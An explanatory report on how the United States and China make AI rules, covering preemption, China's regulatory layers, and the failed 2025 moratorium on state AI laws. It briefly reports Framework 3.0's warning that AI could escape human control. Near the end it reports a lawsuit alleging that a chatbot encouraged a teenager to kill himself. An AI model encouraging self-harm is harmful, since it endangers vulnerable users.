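# US and Chinese approaches to AI safety regulation, and the failed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

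## How do the United States and China each make rules for AI?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and they regulate it through different institutions. The US Constitution divides the power to make rules between the federal government and the fifty states. In China the central government makes most of the important rules, and its internet regulator has taken the lead in writing them. Neither country has a general law on AI. On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and on 26 July the Chinese government announced a plan for governing AI worldwide.

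### Who makes the rules in the United States

Congress could regulate AI for the whole country with one statute, but most bills need sixty of the hundred senators to end debate, then a majority in both chambers and the president's signature. Congress has passed laws that address some aspects of AI but no general AI law. The law professor Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the gap "a vacuum where public accountability should reside".

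The president directs federal agencies, often by executive order, but an agency can write binding rules only under powers that Congress has given it. The clearest case for AI is export control, where the Commerce Department decides which advanced chips companies may sell abroad. The administration made two changes to these controls without a vote in Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in December 2025 the administration agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. On 16 November 2026 Commerce issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

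The states do not need such a grant, because each has a general power to govern for public health, safety and welfare, which American courts call the "police power". A state can regulate AI until federal law displaces its rules. Cities also regulate AI. Portland, Oregon, for example, restricts private businesses' use of facial recognition in places open to the public. Lau and colleagues expect that the states may move faster than Congress after the November 2026 elections, which gave Democrats control of both chambers of the next Congress and increased the number of Democratic governors to thirty.

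### Preemption, floors and ceilings

When federal and state law conflict, federal law prevails, because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes it "the supreme Law of the Land". Lawyers call this preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, from implied preemption, where a court infers the displacement from the federal law's structure and purpose. Implied preemption includes field preemption and conflict preemption.

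For example, suppose a state requires the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models of its time) to report any serious safety incident within 24 hours. Congress then passes a law that gives developers 72 hours.

If the statute also bars states from setting their own deadlines, that is express preemption, and the 24-hour rule no longer applies. Courts still have to interpret the clause, and the Supreme Court has given particular meanings to some stock phrases in such clauses, so a few words can decide how much state law stays in force.

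If the statute has no such clause, a developer could still argue that the state law conflicts with it. The developer could not show that obeying both laws is impossible, because a company that reports within 24 hours also meets the 72-hour deadline. (The Supreme Court does not take "impossible" literally. It has found compliance impossible even where a company could have avoided the conflict by taking its product off the market.) The developer could instead argue obstacle preemption, also called "frustration of purpose" (Duke University, 2022), which applies when a company could obey both laws but the state's rule undermines the federal goal. If Congress had chosen 72 hours so that engineers could finish a first investigation before reporting, a court might well strike down the 24-hour rule on this ground.

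Even without a conflict between state and federal law, field preemption applies where federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves states no room to add to it, or where the federal interest dominates the subject. The Supreme Court has found field preemption in nuclear safety, the registration of foreign nationals and locomotive equipment. If Congress built a licensing system for frontier models as complete as the one for nuclear safety, the 24-hour rule could be preempted even if the federal statute contained nothing about reporting.

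Judges sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has invoked this presumption inconsistently, and that lower courts have disagreed since 2016 about whether it applies to clauses that expressly override state law. Congress can reduce the uncertainty with a savings clause, which lists kinds of state law that the federal statute leaves in place.

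A second choice is whether the federal standard is a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a minimum that states may exceed. A 72-hour floor would leave the state's 24-hour rule in place, because it is stricter, but would override a state rule allowing 30 days. A ceiling is both a minimum and a maximum, so a 72-hour ceiling would override the 24-hour rule too and give developers three days everywhere. The moratorium, by contrast, would have stopped the state from enforcing its 24-hour rule without setting any federal deadline. A floor is still under consideration in Congress. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is redrafting the FRONTIER Act so that it would displace only state AI laws less stringent than its own terms.

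Supporters of a federal ceiling argue that it gives companies with national markets one set of rules, written by specialists. Opponents argue that states can try different rules and answer more directly to their voters, and that state courts compensate people whom federal rules overlook. Both sides in the moratorium fight drew on these arguments, which are much older than AI.

### The layers of Chinese rule-making

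China has no equivalent of this contest between levels of government. Local authorities write some AI rules, on autonomous vehicles for example, but their main job is to carry out national policy. Whether a Chinese AI document is binding depends largely on which national body issued it.

China's highest-ranking rules are laws passed by the national legislature, the National People's Congress, or its Standing Committee. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* identifies three as the main ones that apply to AI, though none is specifically an AI law: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI that directs the state to support innovation and strengthen risk prevention and supervision, but places no detailed duties on companies.

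The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank below laws. None of the AI-specific rules in Legal 500's survey is an administrative regulation. The State Council has mattered more for planning legislation, and its plans for an AI law have wavered. Its work plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law, but the 2025 plan replaced that entry with looser wording, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that the 2026 agenda again called for faster work on comprehensive legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official of the state planning agency, repeated the promise and added safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The legislature has not published an official draft, though two groups of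 Chinese scholars have published their own drafts, which have no legal force.

Most of China's binding AI rules come from the third layer, the measures and provisions of ministries and agencies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of AI services offered to the public, has led most of them, usually with other ministries co-signing. Chinese regulators write rules for one technology at a time. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, those on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or altered media) and generative AI in 2023, those on labelling AI content in September 2025, and those on AI companions in July 2026. New rules can reuse tools from earlier ones. The 2022 rules introduced algorithm filing, which requires providers of certain public-facing services to register their algorithms, and the deep synthesis and generative AI rules also require it.

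Technical standards make up the fourth layer. Mandatory national standards, marked GB, are binding, while regulators refer to non-binding recommended standards, marked GB/T, when judging whether a company has complied, so ignoring those is also risky for a provider. The government issued 27 AI-related national standards in 2025. In early December 2026, the industry ministry proposed a mandatory standard on the ethics of humanoid robots, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*.

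The last layer consists of plans, principles and frameworks that bind nobody directly. The most prominent current example is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, drafted under the CAC's guidance. A Chinese law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) described the framework as a benchmark that regulators may follow, not a mandatory rule. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) treated the previous version as a roadmap for future standards. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court also issued guidance on AI disputes, which is neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026).

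In China, non-binding documents can become binding rules, sometimes quickly. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traces one example. In December 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee issued an outline on the rule of law that called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, the first Party document to do so. The CAC published draft rules on algorithms in August 2021 and the final version that December, followed by rules on deepfakes in November 2022. Companies and scholars had some influence. Regulators replaced "deepfakes" with "deep synthesis", a neutral term popularised by the technology company Tencent, and reporting on food couriers' working conditions led to protections for workers in the algorithm rules. Regulators also sometimes relax their proposals. Their April 2023 draft on generative AI required training data and output to be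 "true and accurate", a standard no chatbot could reliably meet, and the final text was much less restrictive.

Sheehan argues that China's AI rules change how companies build and release products, and that researchers can study those effects whatever the leadership might do in a given case. He is responding to some Western commentators who dismiss the rules on the ground that the Party can ignore them whenever it likes, an objection he thinks has some merit.

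### *Anquan*: safety or security?

*Anquan* (安全) is the ordinary Chinese word for both safety and security. An English translator usually has to choose between the two, a choice that a Chinese writer can leave open. The word appears twice on the cover of Framework 3.0. The official English uses "AI Safety" for the document's subject and "Cybersecurity" for the field of the committee that wrote it.

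Translating *anquan* as "safety" can mislead because English-speaking AI researchers use "AI safety" in a fairly specific sense, to mean preventing accidents and loss of control with very capable systems. *Anquan* also covers hacking, state security and politically sensitive content. The 2022 algorithm rules require providers to assess the *anquan* of their own systems, and translating this as "safety assessment" suggests tests for dangerous behaviour. But Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that the assessments' main purpose was to stop the spread of politically sensitive content and content that infringed citizens' rights.

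The same ambiguity affects a pledge on AI *anquan* that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, read it as a surprising consensus with Western developers on safeguards against catastrophe. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes that reading. Ten of the seventeen companies had contributed to a national standard, released in March 2025, that lists 31 safety risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. It also requires developers to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The overlap is good evidence that the signatories had content control in mind, but weaker evidence that they meant only that, since a standard for public chatbots would focus on what chatbots write anyway.

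The wider reading of *anquan* fits other documents badly. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. Sheehan notes that the call appears alongside food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, while the leadership addressed AI-generated content in a separate section. He concludes that it concerned large-scale threats to the public, but he could not tell exactly which ones. He translates *anquan* as "safety/security" when the context doesn't make clear which is meant.

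Framework 3.0 contains both meanings. Its preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and that the speed and direction of its progress might escape human control. The framework also lists supply cut-offs caused by some countries' export controls among the risks inherent in AI, according to the South Korean news site OhmyNews in *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*. If an American negotiator agreed to discuss "AI safety risks" as that list defines them, the talks would include US chip policy.

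### Three things that "AI safety regulation" can mean

In English, people also use one phrase for three kinds of rule, which causes much of the argument about which country is stricter.

Consumer and content rules govern what an AI product does to its users and what it shows them. They include China's labelling rules, companion rules and political content controls, as well as Portland's facial recognition ordinance.

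Rules on catastrophic risk address the possibility that a model causes mass casualties or very large damage, either through misuse or because its operators lose control of it. They typically apply to frontier models and require measures such as safety testing or incident reporting, which means telling an authority about a serious failure within a set time. Trahan's redraft of the FRONTIER Act, for example, would expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Framework 3.0 also warns about loss of control, but its warnings are not binding.

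National security controls restrict who may obtain a technology. The US chip rules are the main example, and China has its own controls, including export licences for certain legged robots from 29 December 2026. Such controls may slow a rival's progress, but they do not require domestic developers to make their models safer.

A country can be strict in one of these areas and lax in another. China clearly regulates the safety of chatbots that the public can use, but showing that it regulates catastrophic risk requires evidence from different documents.

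### Timeline

- **2022:** China's rules on recommendation algorithms take effect and introduce algorithm filing.
- **25 November 2022:** Chinese regulators finalise the deep synthesis rules, five days before OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **July 2023:** The CAC and other agencies issue interim measures on generative AI.
- **November 2023:** The United States and China both sign the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks at a British summit.
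- **July 2024:** The Chinese Communist Party's leadership calls for a system to supervise AI *anquan*.
- **1 July 2025:** The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium on state AI laws.
- **26 July 2025:** China announces its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai.
- **14 September 2026:** China releases AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0.
- **September 2026:** Presidents Trump and Xi agree in Washington to set up a channel on AI risks and incidents, as recounted in SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*.
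- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win both chambers of Congress; in Beijing, Wang Ruomeng promises faster work on a comprehensive AI law.
- **16 November 2026:** The US Commerce Department issues its interim rule on Chinese access to restricted chips through overseas data centres.

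## What did the 2025 moratorium say, and how would it have worked?

The moratorium began as a subsection of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending package that carried most of President Trump's budget agenda. The House Energy and Commerce Committee released its part of the bill on 11 May 2025. Section 43201 would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems, partly with commercial AI, and subsection (c) would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Lawmakers rewrote the provision five times in the next seven weeks. By the end it was a condition on a broadband grant, and its sponsor insisted that any state could avoid it by turning down the money.

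### The House text

The first version, in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), would have barred states and their "political subdivisions" (such as counties and cities) from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years after the moratorium's enactment. Legislatures could still have passed AI laws, but officials could not have enforced new or existing ones until 2035.

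The moratorium's reach depended on its definitions. It defined an AI model as a software component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs, and an AI system as any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs even partly on AI. The broadest term, "automated decision system", covered any calculation based on machine learning, statistics or data analysis that yields a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". That would probably include a bank's credit score, though banks used credit scores long before they were called AI.

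A "rule of construction" described the laws that states could go on enforcing. AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, reproduces the version that the House passed. It set three conditions:

- The law's main purpose and effect had to be removing legal obstacles to AI, or streamlining procedures such as permits and zoning to help people adopt it.
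- The law could not impose substantive requirements on AI, such as design, documentation or liability rules, unless they came from federal law or from a general law that treated comparable non-AI systems in the same way.
- Any fee had to be reasonable, based on cost and equal for AI and comparable systems.

Supporters and critics disagreed about how these conditions fitted together. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide from the free-market R Street Institute, treated them as separate exceptions, so an ordinary consumer protection law would survive because it applies to AI and everything else alike. The law professor Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, found no support for that claim in the text. The conditions are joined by "and", so a law would have to meet all of them, and hardly any consumer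 protection law has helping AI as its main purpose.

The word probably mattered less than this suggests, because a general fraud law would have needed an exception only if it counted as a law regulating AI. Frazier and Thierer expected that courts might apply the presumption against preemption and confine the ban to laws aimed directly at AI. Still, a company sued for fraud over its chatbot could have tried a new argument, that the ban covered the fraud law.

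The House made two substantive changes before the vote, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The ban now covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce", and it no longer covered any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that the changes followed consultation with consumer protection groups and would protect the enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material. Under the second change, a state that made deceptive election deepfakes a crime could have kept prosecuting them, while Arizona's civil penalty for the same conduct would have lapsed.

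The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. The Rules Committee had defeated an attempt by Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, to remove the moratorium. The Energy and Commerce Committee had approved the moratorium without holding a hearing on it, according to *The House Is Close To Passing a Moratorium on State Efforts* (2025) by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that opposed the measure.

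### Which laws would it have reached?

In late June, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published the most detailed list of laws the moratorium would have made unenforceable, in the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. Her list was based on a later Senate version, but the central ban had hardly changed. It includes Colorado's duty on developers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, California's requirement that developers publish information about their training data, and Utah's rule that certain businesses tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. It also includes bans on rent-setting algorithms in Colorado and three cities, and the provisions in seventeen states' privacy laws that let consumers opt out of automated profiling. The moratorium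 would also have blocked enforcement of Portland's facial recognition ordinance, the opening example in Hung's article.

Some of Cantwell's examples are less convincing. She counts Arkansas's 1981 restriction on automatic telephone dialling as an AI law because such machines work without a human. Federal law defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and a machine that dials a list of numbers does not obviously do any of these.

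Few of the laws that the moratorium was meant to stop existed yet. The Center for American Progress noted that IAPP's tracker listed only five broad state laws on private-sector AI, and that Colorado's, the one industry disliked most, would not take full effect until February 2026. Supporters worried more about future laws. Frazier and Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in state legislatures. They singled out New York's proposed Responsible AI Safety and Education Act and a similar bill in Illinois because both would require developers to file reports and undergo outside audits. No state had yet enacted a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models, so the moratorium would have blocked such laws before anyone could see how they worked.

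### Why a plain ban was vulnerable

As an ordinary bill, the moratorium would have needed sixty votes in the Senate, which Weil thought it almost certainly lacked. The House therefore put it in a reconciliation bill. Reconciliation, which Congress created in 1974, limits debate on budget bills so that a simple majority can pass them.

To stop the majority from using this route for other policies, the Byrd rule excludes "extraneous" provisions. A provision must change federal spending or revenue, or the terms and conditions on which the government spends or collects money, and its budgetary effect must be more than "merely incidental" to its other effects. Any senator can object to a provision on these grounds, and keeping it then takes sixty votes. In practice, the parliamentarian, the nonpartisan official who advises on Senate rules, hears both parties beforehand, and the majority usually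 removes whatever she advises against.

The House ban had a weak connection to the budget. The $500 million in section 43201 was for the Commerce Department's own computers. States received none of it, so a ban on their laws could hardly be a condition of receiving it. Weil cited two rulings from 2021, when Democrats held the majority. The parliamentarian advised against a higher minimum wage, which the Congressional Budget Office had estimated would substantially affect the federal budget, and against legal status for some undocumented immigrants. Both had clearer budget effects than the moratorium.

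Frazier and Thierer describe the argument supporters could make, that a uniform national market would help the economy grow and so raise tax revenue. But Congress could defend almost any economic policy that way, and a minimum wage increase had failed despite stronger estimates of its budget effects. Republicans could in theory have overruled the parliamentarian, but Senate majority leader John Thune had already rejected doing so for tax and border provisions, calling it "totally akin to killing the filibuster".

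### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a new version of the moratorium on 5 June. It was now part of the law that governs BEAD, the $42.45 billion programme of federal grants to states for building broadband networks. Cruz's version also added $500 million to the programme and let states spend the money on AI infrastructure as well. TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), from an advocacy group, reprints the text. Subsection (p) barred the government from committing BEAD money to any state that broke the moratorium, and subsection (q) contained the moratorium. The new version dropped the House's exception for criminal penalties.

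The Senate draft was still largely a ban, because subsection (q) applied to every "eligible entity", meaning every state and territory, whether or not it took any new money. The Center for American Progress judged in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions* (2025) that the Senate draft, like the House's, was unlikely to survive the Byrd rule.

Cruz's next draft renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and applied it only to states that received BEAD commitments after the bill became law. It also reserved $25 million of the new money for negotiating bulk-purchase agreements for AI infrastructure. The parliamentarian cleared the provision on the weekend of 21 June, and Axios (2025) reported that it could now pass without sixty votes. The law firm blog Inside Global Tech (2025) attributed the clearance to the provision's link to federal spending. A promise not to enforce AI laws could now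 count as a condition of a grant, whereas the House ban could not.

The clearance lasted less than a week. Senators told Axios on 26 June that the parliamentarian had reopened her review and wanted a rewrite (*Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review*, 2025). Senate Democrats announced her new advice the next day. According to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*, the provision could stay only if its conditions applied to the new $500 million and not to the existing $42.45 billion. Republicans released a revised text the same day.

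### Would states have risked their existing broadband money?

A federal agency "obligates" money when it legally commits to pay it, and "deobligates" the money when it withdraws that commitment. By June 2025 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, had obligated the whole $42.45 billion to states and territories. They had spent some of it on administration and training, as Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) noted, but they could not start building until NTIA approved their final plans. If NTIA deobligated the money, a state could lose funds that it regarded as its own.

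Cruz maintained that states risked losing only the new money. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, his summary of the "temporary pause" draft, describes the pause as a condition that applies "if - and only if" a state chooses to take a share of the $500 million. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025) reports that his office said the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed this reading.

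In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell read the same draft as a condition on all $42.45 billion. Subsection (p) covered money made available to carry out "this section", which was the entire BEAD statute. It also covered payments to subgrantees, the companies that would build the networks. States had not yet committed money to those companies, so she argued that the whole programme would freeze until states certified compliance with the pause. NTIA could also take back a state's grant and reissue it with the AI condition attached.

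Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) took a position between the two senators in *The AI Moratorium* (2025), the first of three commentaries under that main title. They agreed with Cruz that the pause itself bound only states that accepted new commitments. But Cruz had also amended subsection (g), the existing rule on deobligation, to let NTIA take back "grant funds" from a state that broke the pause, with no limit on which funds or when the state had received them. A state that took a small share of the new money and later broke the pause, even by accident, could therefore lose its whole BEAD grant. A state that refused the new money was mostly safe, but if NTIA took back its grant for another reason, such as wasteful spending, the state would have to accept the pause to get the money back.

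The 27 June text amended subsection (g) so that NTIA could deobligate a state's money for breaking the pause only if the state had accepted some of the new funds. In its second commentary, LawAI concluded that this protected states that refused the new funds, but that a state that accepted them could still lose everything. *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (Neenan, 2025) reported that by 30 June Cruz's office was similarly saying that states could lose BEAD money only if they took the extra funds.

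Cantwell used Utah as her case study. The state's BEAD allocation was $317 million, about 0.75% of the programme. If NTIA had divided the new $500 million in the same proportions, Utah would have received about $3.7 million, or slightly less after the $25 million set-aside. Utah also had an AI law to give up, its disclosure rule for generative AI.

| Reading | Utah takes the new money, then enforces its AI law | Utah refuses the new money |
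|---|---|---|
| Cruz, on the 25 June text | $3.7 million at risk | Nothing at risk |
| Cantwell, on the 25 June text | $321 million at risk | $317 million at risk |
| Bullock and Arnold, on the 25 June text | $321 million at risk | Nothing, unless NTIA first took back the grant for another reason |
| LawAI, on the 27 June text | $321 million at risk | Nothing at risk |

On LawAI's reading, Utah would have risked about $85 of existing money for each new dollar, as would any state with a proportional share. The definitions were loose enough to give a cautious state good reason to refuse. LawAI expected wealthier states that wanted to regulate AI, such as California and New York, to refuse the money, while poorer and more rural states might accept it. The pause would then have applied in only some states, even though its supporters wanted to end the patchwork of state laws.

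Cantwell's remaining objection was that states might not be free to refuse the new money. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had to approve each state's final plan, and she warned that he could withhold approval until the state took the money. The text did not explicitly give him that power, and Cruz's office told Neenan that Cantwell was "still wrong". But Lutnick had publicly praised the bill for creating "a single national standard for AI", which a truly optional programme could not do. Tech Policy Press added that NTIA already attached new terms when it approved plans and believed it could amend existing awards. In December 2025 Trump tried to use BEAD money as leverage against state AI laws through an executive order, without a new statute.

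States that accepted would also have faced lawsuits. Bullock and Arnold thought that private companies could probably enforce the pause, because subsection (q) was a flat prohibition and did not make the loss of grant money the only penalty. They relied on *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), in which the Supreme Court let airlines block state rules under a similarly worded law. If Utah had sued a company under its disclosure rule, the company could have cited the pause as a defence. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that this created a second procedural weakness, since a right for outsiders to sue is hard to describe as a term of a grant between the government and a state. The drafters could have solved the problem by adding a sentence that limited the penalty to the new BEAD money, but they never did.

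### Constitutional limits on funding conditions

Congress can offer states money on terms it could not impose directly, within limits set by the Supreme Court. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court upheld a law that withheld 5% of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. It held that conditions must be unambiguous and related to the purpose of the spending, and warned that financial pressure could at some point become compulsion. The Court first found a condition coercive in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012). States that declined to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, could have lost all their existing Medicaid money, which could exceed a tenth of a state's budget.

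On Cruz's reading, the pause would probably have passed these tests. Few judges would find that an offer of $3.7 million coerced Utah, and making AI infrastructure part of BEAD's purpose connected the condition to the spending. The pause would have been harder to defend on Cantwell's reading. A single grant of $317 million is far less than a tenth of Utah's annual budget, so the comparison with Medicaid is weak. The stronger objection is about notice. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), the Court held that states must be able to know the terms when they accept federal money, and states had accepted their BEAD grants with no AI condition. Two senators and a group of lawyers had also read the same draft in three different ways, which would have made it harder for the government to show that the condition was unambiguous.

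The House ban faced a different objection, because states could not refuse it. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government, and the Supreme Court has concluded that Congress cannot order states to pass laws or forbid them to. Hung argues that the House text strained these limits by shutting states out of a whole field, whether or not their laws conflicted with federal ones. Its defenders could fairly have replied that the moratorium protected private companies from regulation, as the Airline Deregulation Act does. That act is also worded as a ban on state rules, but the Court distinguished it on this ground from the federal ban on states legalising sports betting, which it struck down in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018).

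### The five-year compromise

On 29 June Cruz reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium. She wanted to protect state laws on children's safety online and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which shields recording artists from AI imitations of their voices. The full text, in the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, shortened the pause from ten years to five and kept the condition on the new $500 million. It also kept the deobligation clause, so a state that took the money could still lose its whole grant.

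The main change was to the exception for generally applicable laws, which now listed examples, including laws on deceptive business practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But such a law could address AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

In the third commentary, published that night, Arnold and Bullock concluded that the qualification would probably defeat the purpose of the list. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, and a court could easily call that disproportionate. The drafters might have meant the qualification to apply only to the last item on the list, judge-made common law, but the comma before the qualification suggested that it applied to every item. Common law was also the item least likely to need the limit, because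 it applies to everyone. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* took the opposite view, that states would stretch the exception to pass AI rules under other names. Either way, courts would have spent much of the five years deciding what "disproportionate" meant.

Blackburn's office soon confirmed to Axios (2025) that the deal was off, and the Senate removed the whole provision on 1 July.

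## Why did the Senate remove it by 99 votes to 1?

By the time the Senate voted, hardly anyone still defended the moratorium. Blackburn had abandoned her compromise with Cruz the evening before, and Cruz voted to remove the provision. Until that evening, the moratorium had the support of White House technology advisers, Republican leaders in Congress and the largest technology companies, and it may have been one Republican vote away from surviving.

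### The case for stopping the states

Supporters objected mainly to a "patchwork" of fifty sets of obligations, some of them incompatible. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Cruz at a hearing in May that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". Fred Humphries, Microsoft's head of US government affairs, warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security" in Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). The ban was also a top priority for Meta and for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups.

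Two White House advisers publicly supported the moratorium. David Sacks, President Trump's AI and cryptocurrency "czar", called it the "correct small government position" and wanted a moderate federal regime in place of state rules. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued that a national standard would help smaller companies most. Start-up founders made the same point in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a collection of endorsements that Cruz's staff published. A large company can pay lawyers to track the laws of fifty states, but the American Innovators Network, a start-up lobby, said its members had to do so on "a paper-thin budget".

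Some supporters of the moratorium had a different worry, that individual states would regulate AI too strictly. The Club for Growth, a conservative campaign group, objected that California and Colorado might "regulate AI to death". According to PolitiQuote's *There is no way for AI to develop reasonably*, Cruz told an Axios conference that cities would add their own rules, and asked whether his audience wanted Gavin Newsom, California's governor, and Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, to set them. This objection would apply even if California alone passed a demanding law and the other 49 states did nothing, leaving companies with no conflicting rules to reconcile.

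The supporters' main difficulty was that they wanted a national standard and the moratorium did not contain one. The National Retail Federation answered that a pause would give Congress time to write one. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, preferred "getting regulation right over getting it fast". But Congress had already had plenty of time without passing a general online privacy law or any of several bills on AI imitations of artists. A pause would also have removed one of the few pressures on Congress to act, because companies that no longer faced state laws would have had less reason to want a federal one.

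### Republicans who wanted it out

Many states run by Republicans had AI laws of their own to protect. Stanford researchers counted 131 AI regulations in 43 states since 2016, according to The Markup. On 27 June, seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Senate majority leader John Thune and House speaker Mike Johnson to remove the moratorium. The governors praised the rest of the bill but said "one small portion" threatened to undo the states' work against the misuse of AI. Sanders had been Trump's press secretary in his first term, so the moratorium's supporters could not easily dismiss the letter as hostility to the president.

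Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) lists the seventeen governors who signed the letter. Their states elected 32 of the 53 Republican senators, including Thune of South Dakota, which helps to explain why the letter mattered in the Senate. Cruz's state, Texas, is not on the list.

State attorneys general enforce consumer protection law, and in May forty of them, from both parties, signed a letter calling the measure "irresponsible" and "sweeping and wholly destructive", according to StateScoop. Charity Clark of Vermont, who led the effort, cited scams, elections and data privacy in VermontBiz's *AG Clark leads bipartisan letter to Congress*. The attorneys general also had an institutional interest, because they would have lost their own cases under the moratorium.

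Blackburn's reasons were more specific. Nashville is the centre of the country music industry, and she wanted to keep the ELVIS Act. She had also worked for years on children's online safety. On 18 June she held a public discussion with Cantwell and the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee about the moratorium's effect on consumers. However, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported that she had proposed a two-year moratorium, which Cruz rejected.

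Other Republicans had doubts of varying strength. Josh Hawley of Missouri vowed to remove the provision. Rick Scott of Florida wanted states to keep innovating, while Ron Johnson of Wisconsin said only that ten years "might be a little long". The Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank, thought the measure would stop states from protecting their citizens.

The moratorium also put the bill at risk in the House. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had voted for the bill in May, but in June she said that she had not known it contained the moratorium and would vote against the final version if the Senate kept the provision. The House had passed the bill by a single vote, so hers alone could have decided the outcome.

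### Democrats, parents and advocacy groups

Democrats opposed the whole budget bill, and some Republicans agreed with them about the moratorium. Jeff Merkley of Oregon attacked the moratorium on the Senate floor on 3 June as a blanket ban "buried nearly 300 pages into this bill" (Congressional Record, *AI Civil Rights Act*, 2025). Cantwell focused on the broadband money and consumer laws, which were easier for Republicans to support.

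Outside Congress, the opposition ranged from the Teamsters, a large trade union, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to the National Association of Evangelicals. Civil rights groups worried about discrimination in housing, credit and employment, and unions worried about automation. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also wrote to senators. One was Megan Garcia of Florida, who is suing the maker of a chatbot that she says encouraged her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability".

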